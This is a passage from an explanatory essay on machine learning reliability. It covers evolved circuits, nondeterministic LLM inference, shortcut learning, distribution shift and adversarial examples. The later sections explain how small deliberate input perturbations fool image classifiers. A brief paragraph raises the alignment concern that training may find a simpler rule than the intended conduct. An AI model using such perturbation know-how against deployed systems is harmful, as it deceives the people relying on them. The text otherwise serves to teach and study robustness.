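People designed those compilers and processors, and mostly tried to respect the abstractions they were building on. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an automatic search that had no such constraint. Thompson used a chip made of small cells that a computer can set up as logic gates and connect to their neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, using 100 cells and no clock. This is difficult because a cell responds within a few billionths of a second,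 while one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

The search began with fifty random settings of the 1,800 bits that determine the cells' functions and connections. A computer loaded each setting onto the real chip, played the tones, and scored the setting by how much the average output voltage differed between tones. It then bred the next fifty settings from the better ones, with some random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the output of the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

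Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible at constant values without affecting performance, which left 32 cells that mattered. A few of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, which the wiring diagram leaves out. A description of a system's parts can therefore also be a leaky abstraction if it omits lower-level details that affect the system's behaviour.

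The circuit worked across the 10°C temperature range that had occurred during the search. At 43.0°C and 23.5°C, both outside that range, its output was unsteady. When Thompson loaded the same setting onto a different part of the same chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7%. A further 100 generations of search restored perfect performance there.

A human designer would have used only arrangements in which the gates behave as logic gates, because otherwise the design would be too complicated to work out. But the search favoured any physical effect that raised the score. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that tolerate these differences would score well. He warned that this might not work, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

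### The same weights on different machines

Training a neural network is also an automatic search that rewards behaviour, but it produces a set of numbers, called weights, that a company can copy to any machine. In exact arithmetic, the weights and the input would completely determine the probabilities of the next token. Computers round their results, though, so these probabilities can also depend on details of the machine.

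Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 + 4 and then another 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. A language model does a vast number of these rounded sums for each token, so the order in which a machine adds can slightly change the scores of the possible next tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. In theory the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

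He traces this mainly to how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the batch size. Other people's requests can therefore change the order in which numbers are added, which can change the answer. He rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, the change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42.

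The abstraction omits other details besides load. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that results varied between them even when the model always picked the most likely token. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones greatly reduced the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, also lists driver versions and library updates as sources of variation.

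Changing only the number format can change a model's output for many prompts. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a wider range of values, while FP16 stores more digits of each. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights, the two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts.

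The researchers give an exact condition for when the chosen token changes. Let a be the top-scoring token in one format and b another token, with scores z(a) and z(b). Let Δ(a) and Δ(b) be the amounts by which the scores change in the other format. Then b overtakes a exactly when

Δ(b) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(b).

The left side comes from rounding, and the right side is a's initial lead. When TinyLlama, a small model, was given maths problems, the rounding errors inside the network were about the same whether or not the texts diverged. But the median lead was about 0.00001 where two texts parted, and 5.9 at comparable points in texts that stayed together. After one token changes, the model is continuing a different text, so the answers can drift far apart. Simon's motor showed its structure under a demanding task, but an easy prompt is enough here if two tokens are nearly tied.

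Different text does not always mean a different answer. When a Qwen model with 3 billion weights was run in both BF16 and FP16 to write programs, the text was identical for only 26.2% of the problems, but the programs both passed or both failed on 97.6%. On 100 school maths problems, the same model got 27% right in BF16 and 28% right in FP16. Nine problems were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 outcomes changed while the overall score moved by one point. Comparing accuracy alone therefore does not show whether two versions of a model solve the same problems. On a Llama model that solved 66% of the problems, only 2% of outcomes changed, so the 19% figure may apply more to small models that are often unsure than to the strongest ones.

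Quantising a model to fewer than 16 bits can make such differences harder to repair. Du and colleagues found a partial repair for the 16-bit formats that takes little extra compute. Whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied, they recomputed the last step with 32-bit numbers. For TinyLlama, this raised the number of identical answers from 41 to 63 out of 100. But when they quantised all of a network's main layers to an 8-bit format, the repair gained only one percentage point, because the differences had built up throughout the network before the last step.

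Rounding differences of this kind are normal when running a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three actual faults, which made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and says it holds them to "strict equivalence standards". One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic. About 30% of the people who used Claude's coding tool in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

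The remaining fault combined a rounding mismatch with a compiler bug. On Google's chips, some steps ran with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit ones, so they could give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the options. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and settings. The bug also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

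Anthropic's usual evaluations did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a faulty server can still score well. The company switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and announced it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. Tests on a separate, healthy copy could not have detected a fault in how the live service routed its traffic.

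### Which leaks a better specification can close

The post on Coding Horror calls Spolsky's law "overly dogmatic" and offers a big-integer library as a counterexample. The library multiplies whole numbers of any length on a chip that can multiply only short ones, and the product is the same on every chip. The counterexample holds for the product, because arithmetic defines the correct product completely and programmers can prove that their method returns it. The library still depends on its surroundings in other ways. Longer numbers take longer to multiply, and Yang and colleagues quote the website of GMP, one such library, as saying that most problems with compiling it are due to the compiler.

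If the words "to some degree" in Spolsky's law cover any leak at all, the law is nearly impossible to refute and of little use to an engineer, because every physical device takes time and can break. It is more useful to ask which behaviour a given detail can change, and under what conditions. Atwood also argues that programmers could not maintain large programs without abstractions, so what matters is whether they are better off with a particular one.

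When engineers find a leak, they often add the missing detail to the description. For TCP, "delivers the data" becomes "delivers the data or reports a failure", which covers the chewed cable. The chip designer Arm has added a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle. The operations rewritten by He let a company promise the same answer at any load. Each of these promises has a drawback, usually lower speed, and each requires someone to have noticed the detail first. Chips had been executing instructions speculatively for decades before anyone disclosed Spectre. Some details can only set limits on a promise. A manufacturer can state the temperatures at which a chip will work, but changing the description won't make the chip work in a fire.

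Engineers can fix many of the leaks in served models in this way, because the weights and the rules of arithmetic together define what a server should compute. If two servers disagree, an engineer can repeat the calculation at higher precision and see which server was closer. But this definition only covers whether the server runs the weights faithfully. The model itself can still be wrong, so a thousand identical answers about Feynman could all contain the same mistake.

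The weights have no comparable contract. Training examples, like the matching thermometer readings, can leave the output on other inputs undetermined. A model's developers may have written guidelines, but an instruction to be helpful and honest does not determine the answer to most prompts, and nothing guarantees that training produced a model that follows it.

A learned model can have a full specification if its task is narrow enough. For the network that learned addition modulo 113, arithmetic determines the right answer for every possible input, and a computer could check them all in moments. Nobody can list all the right answers for a general-purpose language model. Its developers mostly have to train and test it under more varied conditions, as Thompson proposed for his circuit, and this protects only against the kinds of variation they thought to include.

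## Shortcut features and distribution shift

A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that the network had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone. The token was a *shortcut feature*, a cue that predicts the right answer on the training distribution but not under the shifts that matter.

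### Nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by sorting the decision rules that a network could follow. A decision rule is any way of assigning outputs to inputs. In their toy task, each image contains either a star or a moon. Stars in the training images appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The possible rules form nested sets:

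all rules ⊃ rules that fit the training set ⊃ rules that also pass ordinary tests ⊃ rules that also survive the shift

A rule that answers "star" whenever the image has a white pixel belongs only to the largest set, because moons have white pixels too. A rule that uses shape belongs to the smallest. A rule that uses position passes every ordinary test, since the test images place stars and moons in the same corners as the training images, but it fails when a star appears at the top left. A rule that counts white pixels also passes, but only as long as moons are smaller than stars. A simple three-layer network trained on these images learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing on images where position no longer indicated the answer.

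A network *overfits* when its rule fits the training examples but fails on held-out examples of the same kind, as the addition network's did while it was still memorising its table. More training data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting, but a million more stars in the same two corners would fit the position rule just as well. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers often blur this difference by calling any model overfit if it relies on a correlation that fails at test time.

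Noise also differs from a shortcut, because it has no consistent direction. If the people who labelled the images made random mistakes, the errors would fall on stars and moons in any position. Errors from a shortcut are predictable to anyone who knows the shortcut. For example, the network will call a moon at the top right a star.

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on which shifts matter. If stars will always stay in their corners, the position rule works as well as any other, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that which rule is the intended one depends on who is judging. The type of network also affects which shortcuts it can learn. They point out that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned this one.

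### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested how far models can diverge when their training is almost identical. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned each one (trained it further) to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer that picks the answer.

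Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs from the same collection, MNLI. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. If two models with 84% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would agree on at most 73% of them.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had built to detect reliance on three cues. A model that relies on one of these cues, word overlap, assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, so it concludes from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the 100 copies scored from 5% to 55%, averaging 28%. Guessing would have given 50%. On simple swaps of subject and object, like the doctor example, they scored from 0% to 66%.

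Chance determined which rule each copy learned, but the resulting errors were systematic. A copy that relied on word overlap failed in the same way on sentence after sentence.

A count in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) helps explain why the ordinary scores did not reveal the problem. Of MNLI's 391,722 training pairs, only 2,380 have a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first. The first sentence implies the second in 2,139 of these, so the cue works about nine times out of ten. The other 241 pairs, where the cue fails, make up 0.06% of the training data. At the same rate, the held-out set of 9,815 pairs would contain about six. A copy could get all six wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

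The best and worst copies scored within ten points of each other in more than half of HANS's thirty subcategories, but more than 25 points apart in at least seven. Sometimes the scores were close because every copy did badly. For example, no copy scored above 4% on the misleading sentences in the passive.

Some evidence also suggests that the copies differ structurally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that handle word overlap and the copies that fail on it lie in separate "basins". A basin is a region of weights with low training error, and moving from one basin to another requires passing through weights with higher error.

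### Shortcuts in newer language models

Models much larger than BERT can also learn shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, about sixty times as many as BERT, on data in which word overlap always went with implication. Its accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS sentences where words overlap without implication. They found no consistent harm from fine-tuning on ordinary machine-written data, which has only a slightly stronger bias than MNLI.

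In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a subtler cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, on sentences that link pairs such as Paris and France, with each kind of fact given its own pattern of parts of speech. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, then completed 94% of the pairs correctly in the familiar pattern. Accuracy fell to 40% when the researchers put pairs into a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact, such as a work's genre, but stayed at 93% when they kept the familiar pattern and replaced key words with their opposites.

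The largest model handled rephrased versions of the familiar sentences better than the smallest, getting 84% right compared with 53%. But on unfamiliar patterns, its accuracy fell by about as much as the smallest model's, which dropped from 93% to 42%.

The researchers planted the cue in that experiment, but they also looked for it in models as companies had released them, using a task in which the model judges the sentiment of short texts. When synonyms replaced the original words, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 69% accurate on familiar patterns and 36% on others, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. Shaib and colleagues call these results speculative because they don't know whether either model had trained on the data. Another weakness is that they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so the unfamiliar patterns were those it had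 already failed on. A model would probably also do worse on those patterns with synonyms, whatever caused the first failure.

Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but models that write out steps can still take shortcuts. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on worked arithmetic problems modulo 38, some of which contained a number (0, 2 or 19) that correlated directly with the answer. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping steps when one of these numbers was present.

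Models that take images as well as text have similar trouble. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests them on questions built around misleading cues, and the best model answered 37.9% correctly. Low scores are expected on such questions, so the result is weak evidence of how often these cues matter in ordinary use.

These studies show that newer models still use shortcuts, but they do not repeat McCoy and colleagues' comparison of many copies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a smaller comparison of models fine-tuned five times each on the same data, with changes only to the *random seed*, the number that sets the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with a billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. That spread is much narrower than BERT's, and every run made the model more harmful than before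 fine-tuning.

### Why training may settle on the simpler rule

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers theoretically and found that gradient descent can lead them to rely on a shortcut even on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed. The researchers attribute this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that the shortcut's correlation with the label creates in the data.

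*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure, which determines what the network does on new inputs. Two networks can do equally well on the training data and still differ in structure, so the paper argues that tests alone cannot show that a widely used, general-purpose system is safe. It calls for a mathematical theory that connects data, structure and behaviour.

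The main theoretical example comes from *singular learning theory*. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs, such as neural networks. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference. A Bayesian gives every setting of the weights a prior probability and updates these probabilities on n examples, instead of training one network.

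Take a region U of the weights around a simple solution and a region V around a more complex and more accurate one. Let ℓ(U) and ℓ(V) be their average losses per example, where the loss is higher the less probability a model gives to the right answer. Let λ(U) and λ(V) be their complexities. A solution has low complexity, roughly, if one can change its weights a good deal without raising the loss much, so it fills a larger part of the space. For large n, using natural logarithms,

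log [P(U) / P(V)] ≈ (λ(V) − λ(U)) log n − (ℓ(U) − ℓ(V)) n

The first term is the advantage of simplicity, which grows slowly with n. The second is the cost of inaccuracy, which grows in proportion to n. The simple solution is therefore more probable as long as

n / log n < (λ(V) − λ(U)) / (ℓ(U) − ℓ(V))

Suppose the complexity gap is 50 and the loss gap is 0.01. The right side is then 5,000, and n / log n reaches 5,000 when n is about 54,500. With 10,000 examples, the log-odds are 50 × 9.21 − 100, or about 360 in favour of the simple solution, which makes it practically certain. With 100,000 examples, they are about 424 in favour of the complex one. Near the threshold, each additional thousand examples multiplies the odds on the complex solution by roughly 9,000, so the change is abrupt.

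In this example, enough data will eventually favour the accurate solution. But if a shortcut never fails on the training distribution, as with the two thermometers that always matched, the loss gap is zero and more data won't remove the simple solution's advantage.

The word-overlap cue occasionally fails, so its loss gap is small but not zero. Suppose a shortcut model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on the 241 pairs where the cue misleads, a better model gives it 0.9, and the two do equally well on everything else. The shortcut's extra loss over the whole training set is then 241 × log 9, or about 530. Dividing this by the logarithm of 391,722 gives about 41. With these invented probabilities, the theory favours the shortcut if the better rule's complexity exceeds the shortcut's by more than 41.

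The formula doesn't imply that the simpler solution is a shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached the simpler solution, which generalised, but ended up with one that memorised. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which rule is simpler.

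Applying the theory to real training requires assuming that gradient descent tends to find the weights that Bayesian inference favours, and that taking more training steps has much the same effect as raising n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make both assumptions but acknowledge that gradient descent may not find those weights. It follows a single path from one starting point and does not weigh all the regions against each other. The experiment by Carroll and colleagues supports the assumptions, because training moved from the simpler solution to the more complex one, but it covers only one kind of task.

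The BERT copies fit the assumption less well. They all trained on the same number of examples, and the formula gives one region overwhelming odds except close to a threshold. Yet the copies' scores varied widely. The starting weights and the order of the examples, which the formula leaves out, must also have mattered.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are most concerned about AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that a system tries to do what a human wants. They worry that even if developers describe the conduct they want in thousands of pages, a rule that produces this conduct on most training inputs could be simpler than one that follows the whole description. We can't tell from the theory how likely this is.

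### Evidence that equally accurate models fare alike

A theory of why models might take shortcuts does not show that equally good models often diverge. McCoy and colleagues used sentences written so that a known cue fails, and most inputs a system meets after a shift are not like that. Under many ordinary shifts, a model's performance on the old distribution predicts its performance on the new one very well.

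In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. The models ranged from old methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, to large neural networks. For each model, they plotted accuracy on the training distribution against accuracy on a shifted one. After they rescaled both axes to spread out the values near 0% and 100%, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts.

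One of the shifts was CIFAR-10.2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Across 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new photographs. The figure was 99.0% for artificial fog and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Longer training, more data or a different network design moved models along the line but rarely off it. Someone could therefore predict a model's score after the shift from its ordinary score alone.

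Two models with the same accuracy could still make different mistakes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often two neural networks give the same answer. Wherever models' accuracies before and after the shift fell on a line, their agreement rates did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. Agreement can be measured without knowing the right answers, and on the datasets where the lines held, the paper used it to predict accuracy after the shift to within two percentage points on average.

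Two networks can disagree much more on shifted inputs even when the increase is predictable. By the line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.2, two networks that agree on 93% of the original images should agree on about 84% of the new ones, so their disagreement more than doubles, from 7% to about 16%. Agreement on ordinary tests therefore helps predict agreement on shifted inputs, but it does not make two networks interchangeable.

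Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. In a second comparison, of 349 models on other questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, whereas random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

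More recent comparisons give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

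Shared errors are weaker evidence of a shared method than these figures suggest. Models that work in different ways can choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible, as students do, so the agreement expected from random guessing is too low a baseline. The models also differed in which questions they answered correctly. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions.

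The models may also agree because they share shortcuts, in which case their agreement does not show that they are right. Majority voting worked for Yang and colleagues' compilers, which did not share errors. But a majority vote of the 15 models tested on Colombian law scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the answers of others, weaker models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with the marking model were counted as correct.

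### Groups that the average hides

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy did not follow the line. One involved Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test tumour detection. The shifted images came from a hospital that was not in the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on the training distribution scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between models did not follow a line here either, so an engineer with unlabelled images from the new hospital could have seen that accuracy on the training distribution was a poor guide to accuracy there.

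A strong overall correlation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data can hide large groups of inputs on which the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models for each dataset and searched the shifted test sets for such groups. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 scans, but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 of them (77%).

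The two correlations are compatible because a large difference in accuracy on the remaining scans can outweigh a small one on the large group. Suppose a model with a high ordinary score gets 80% right on the large group and 90% on the rest, while a model with a lower score gets 82% and 60%. The first model is more accurate overall, by 82% to 77%, although it does worse on the large group, which makes up three-quarters of the scans.

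Searching through enough groups will produce some bad ones by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each group on models not used in the search. The reversal remained. Random groups kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficult or mislabelled images do not explain the result. The effect was weaker but still present when the researchers searched with some families of network and checked with others.

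In six of the seven test settings, the largest group with a clear reversal made up about a quarter or more of the shifted data. In the seventh, which used sketches of objects, it made up 6%. A hospital cannot use these figures to estimate how likely its own patients are to form such a group, because the researchers selected groups that showed the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation is often an artefact of averaging, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference they write that it "can be" one.

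Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that handle both images and text and had no specific training on these datasets. These models' scores on the selected groups still correlated strongly and positively with their ordinary scores, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as proof of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

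Mislabelled data can also reverse the usual positive correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured digits in which colour was a shortcut. When many training labels were wrong and the models had learned to fit them all, the models that did better on the training distribution did worse once the link between colour and digit weakened. Stopping training earlier prevented the reversal.

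Other recent work links the failures of prediction more directly to shortcuts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting accuracy after a shift, including one that uses agreement. The methods failed on datasets whose groups carried strong shortcut correlations, but they ranked models fairly well when the researchers divided one of the image datasets by category, which gave groups without such correlations. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) deals with shifts that change the link between a record's source and its label, as might happen if one hospital began to treat more of the sickest patients. Across five training runs with different seeds, a model's worst-group accuracy before the shift did not strongly predict its worst-group accuracy afterwards.

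There is no single figure for how often equally accurate models diverge, because the rate depends on the inputs and nobody has a representative sample of the shifts that occur in use. Their overall accuracy seems rarely to diverge much when the new inputs resemble the old ones, as with re-collected photographs or later satellite images. It can diverge greatly when a shift breaks a cue that only some of the models rely on, as with the BERT copies. If all the models rely on the same cue, they may fail together, and comparing them will not reveal the failure.

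## Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. The researchers altered a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. People could not see the difference, but a Google network that had recognised the panda in the original classified the altered version as a gibbon.

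After a natural shift to a distribution D, a model's error rate is

Pr[ f(x) is wrong ], with x drawn at random from D.

Against an attacker who may change each input by at most ε, it is

Pr[ f(x + δ) is wrong for at least one δ no larger than ε ], with x drawn at random from P.

A model can do well on the first measure and fail almost completely on the second, because the attacker needs only one bad δ among billions of harmless ones. Agreement on random tests therefore gives little protection, as with the spam filter that let through any message containing a secret string. Unlike that string, which somebody had planted, adversarial examples exist even for networks that nobody has tampered with.

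Adding random noise to training images is a poor substitute for searching for the changes that make a network fail. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it got 89.4% of their adversarial examples wrong. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced it to 17.9%.

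### How small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has n inputs, and its weights have an average size of m. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, all the changes push the output in the same direction, and it moves by

ε × m × n.

A grey image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each input changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, each pixel contributes only 0.0001 on average, but the output rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. If the pixels went up and down at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of equal size the output would typically move by about 0.01, a hundred times less.

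Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The researchers argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough for the same thing to happen, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this linear explanation. It finds that a network's output bends more often along the line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version than along a line in a random direction, so the network is not linear over that range. But an output that bends slightly many times can still rise steadily, so the finding refutes strict linearity more clearly than the idea that small contributions add up.

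The thermometer functions, f_c(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), show how two models that agree perfectly on their training data can differ in their sensitivity to small input changes. Starting from equal readings, a step of length 0.1 in the direction (1, −1) raises the first reading by 0.071 and lowers the second by 0.071. The output rises by about 0.07 when c = 0 but by about 7 when c = 50, because the second function adds 50 times the new gap of 0.141 between the readings. A step of the same length in the direction (1, 1) keeps the readings equal and raises both functions' outputs by about 0.07, so it doesn't reveal the difference between them.

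For a linear classifier, the smallest input change that flips the answer equals the output's distance from the decision threshold divided by the length of the weight vector. Suppose each thermometer function controls a fire alarm that rings at 30 degrees, and both thermometers show 20. The function with c = 0 has the weights (1, 0), so an attacker has to move the readings by 10 degrees to set off the alarm. The function with c = 50 has the weights (51, −50), whose length is about 71, so a change of 0.14 degrees is enough. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows more generally that a linear classifier can have adversarial examples when its weights point in a very different direction from the true rule's, even if ordinary inputs lie well away from its threshold.

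### Features that people cannot see

This arithmetic does not explain why the same altered image often fools several networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks have all learned real patterns in the data that people do not notice.

They define a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a number. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input:

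E[ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

For example, suppose a feature is exactly +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If the attacker can shift it by at most 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.9, and the feature is robust. If a change too small to see can shift it by 1.5, the average falls to −0.5, and the feature now indicates the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

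"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether non-robust features carry real information by using a training set that looks mislabelled. The researchers took each image in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and altered it slightly until a standard network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. In one version they chose the new category at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, under which every dog, for instance, became a "frog". A person looking at the second set would see dogs labelled as frogs and similar mistakes in every other category.

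They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. The networks classified 63.3% of the images correctly after training on the random version and 43.7% after training on the fixed one, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9% (random), 64.4% (fixed) and 96.6% (normal training).

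The fixed version is the stronger test because a network that had learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and these must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of frogs.

The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that non-robust features are not accidents of one training set, because they also help classify new natural images. They resemble shortcut features in that respect, and the shift that makes them fail is a small change made by an attacker.

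### Bugs or features

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that these researchers reproduced many of the experiments with no failed attempts, although two of them had begun as sceptics. The disagreement was mostly about what the results meant.

The alterations might have contained faint traces of visible features. For example, an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards the label "aeroplane" might make it slightly bluer, and a new network could learn from the blue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this by training a simple classifier on robust features alone. After training on the random version, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images, so these traces explain part of that version's result. After training on the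 fixed version, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of that version's result.

Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as a model's own training errors. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the process is the same. If a moderately accurate model labels a horse on grass as a frog because of the green background, a network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

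The most direct challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained the same way from different random starting weights. These alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary images right, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks in his version. It had learned from the visible dogs rather than the alterations. These adversarial examples contained almost no information about real frogs, so he called them "bugs" in one classifier.

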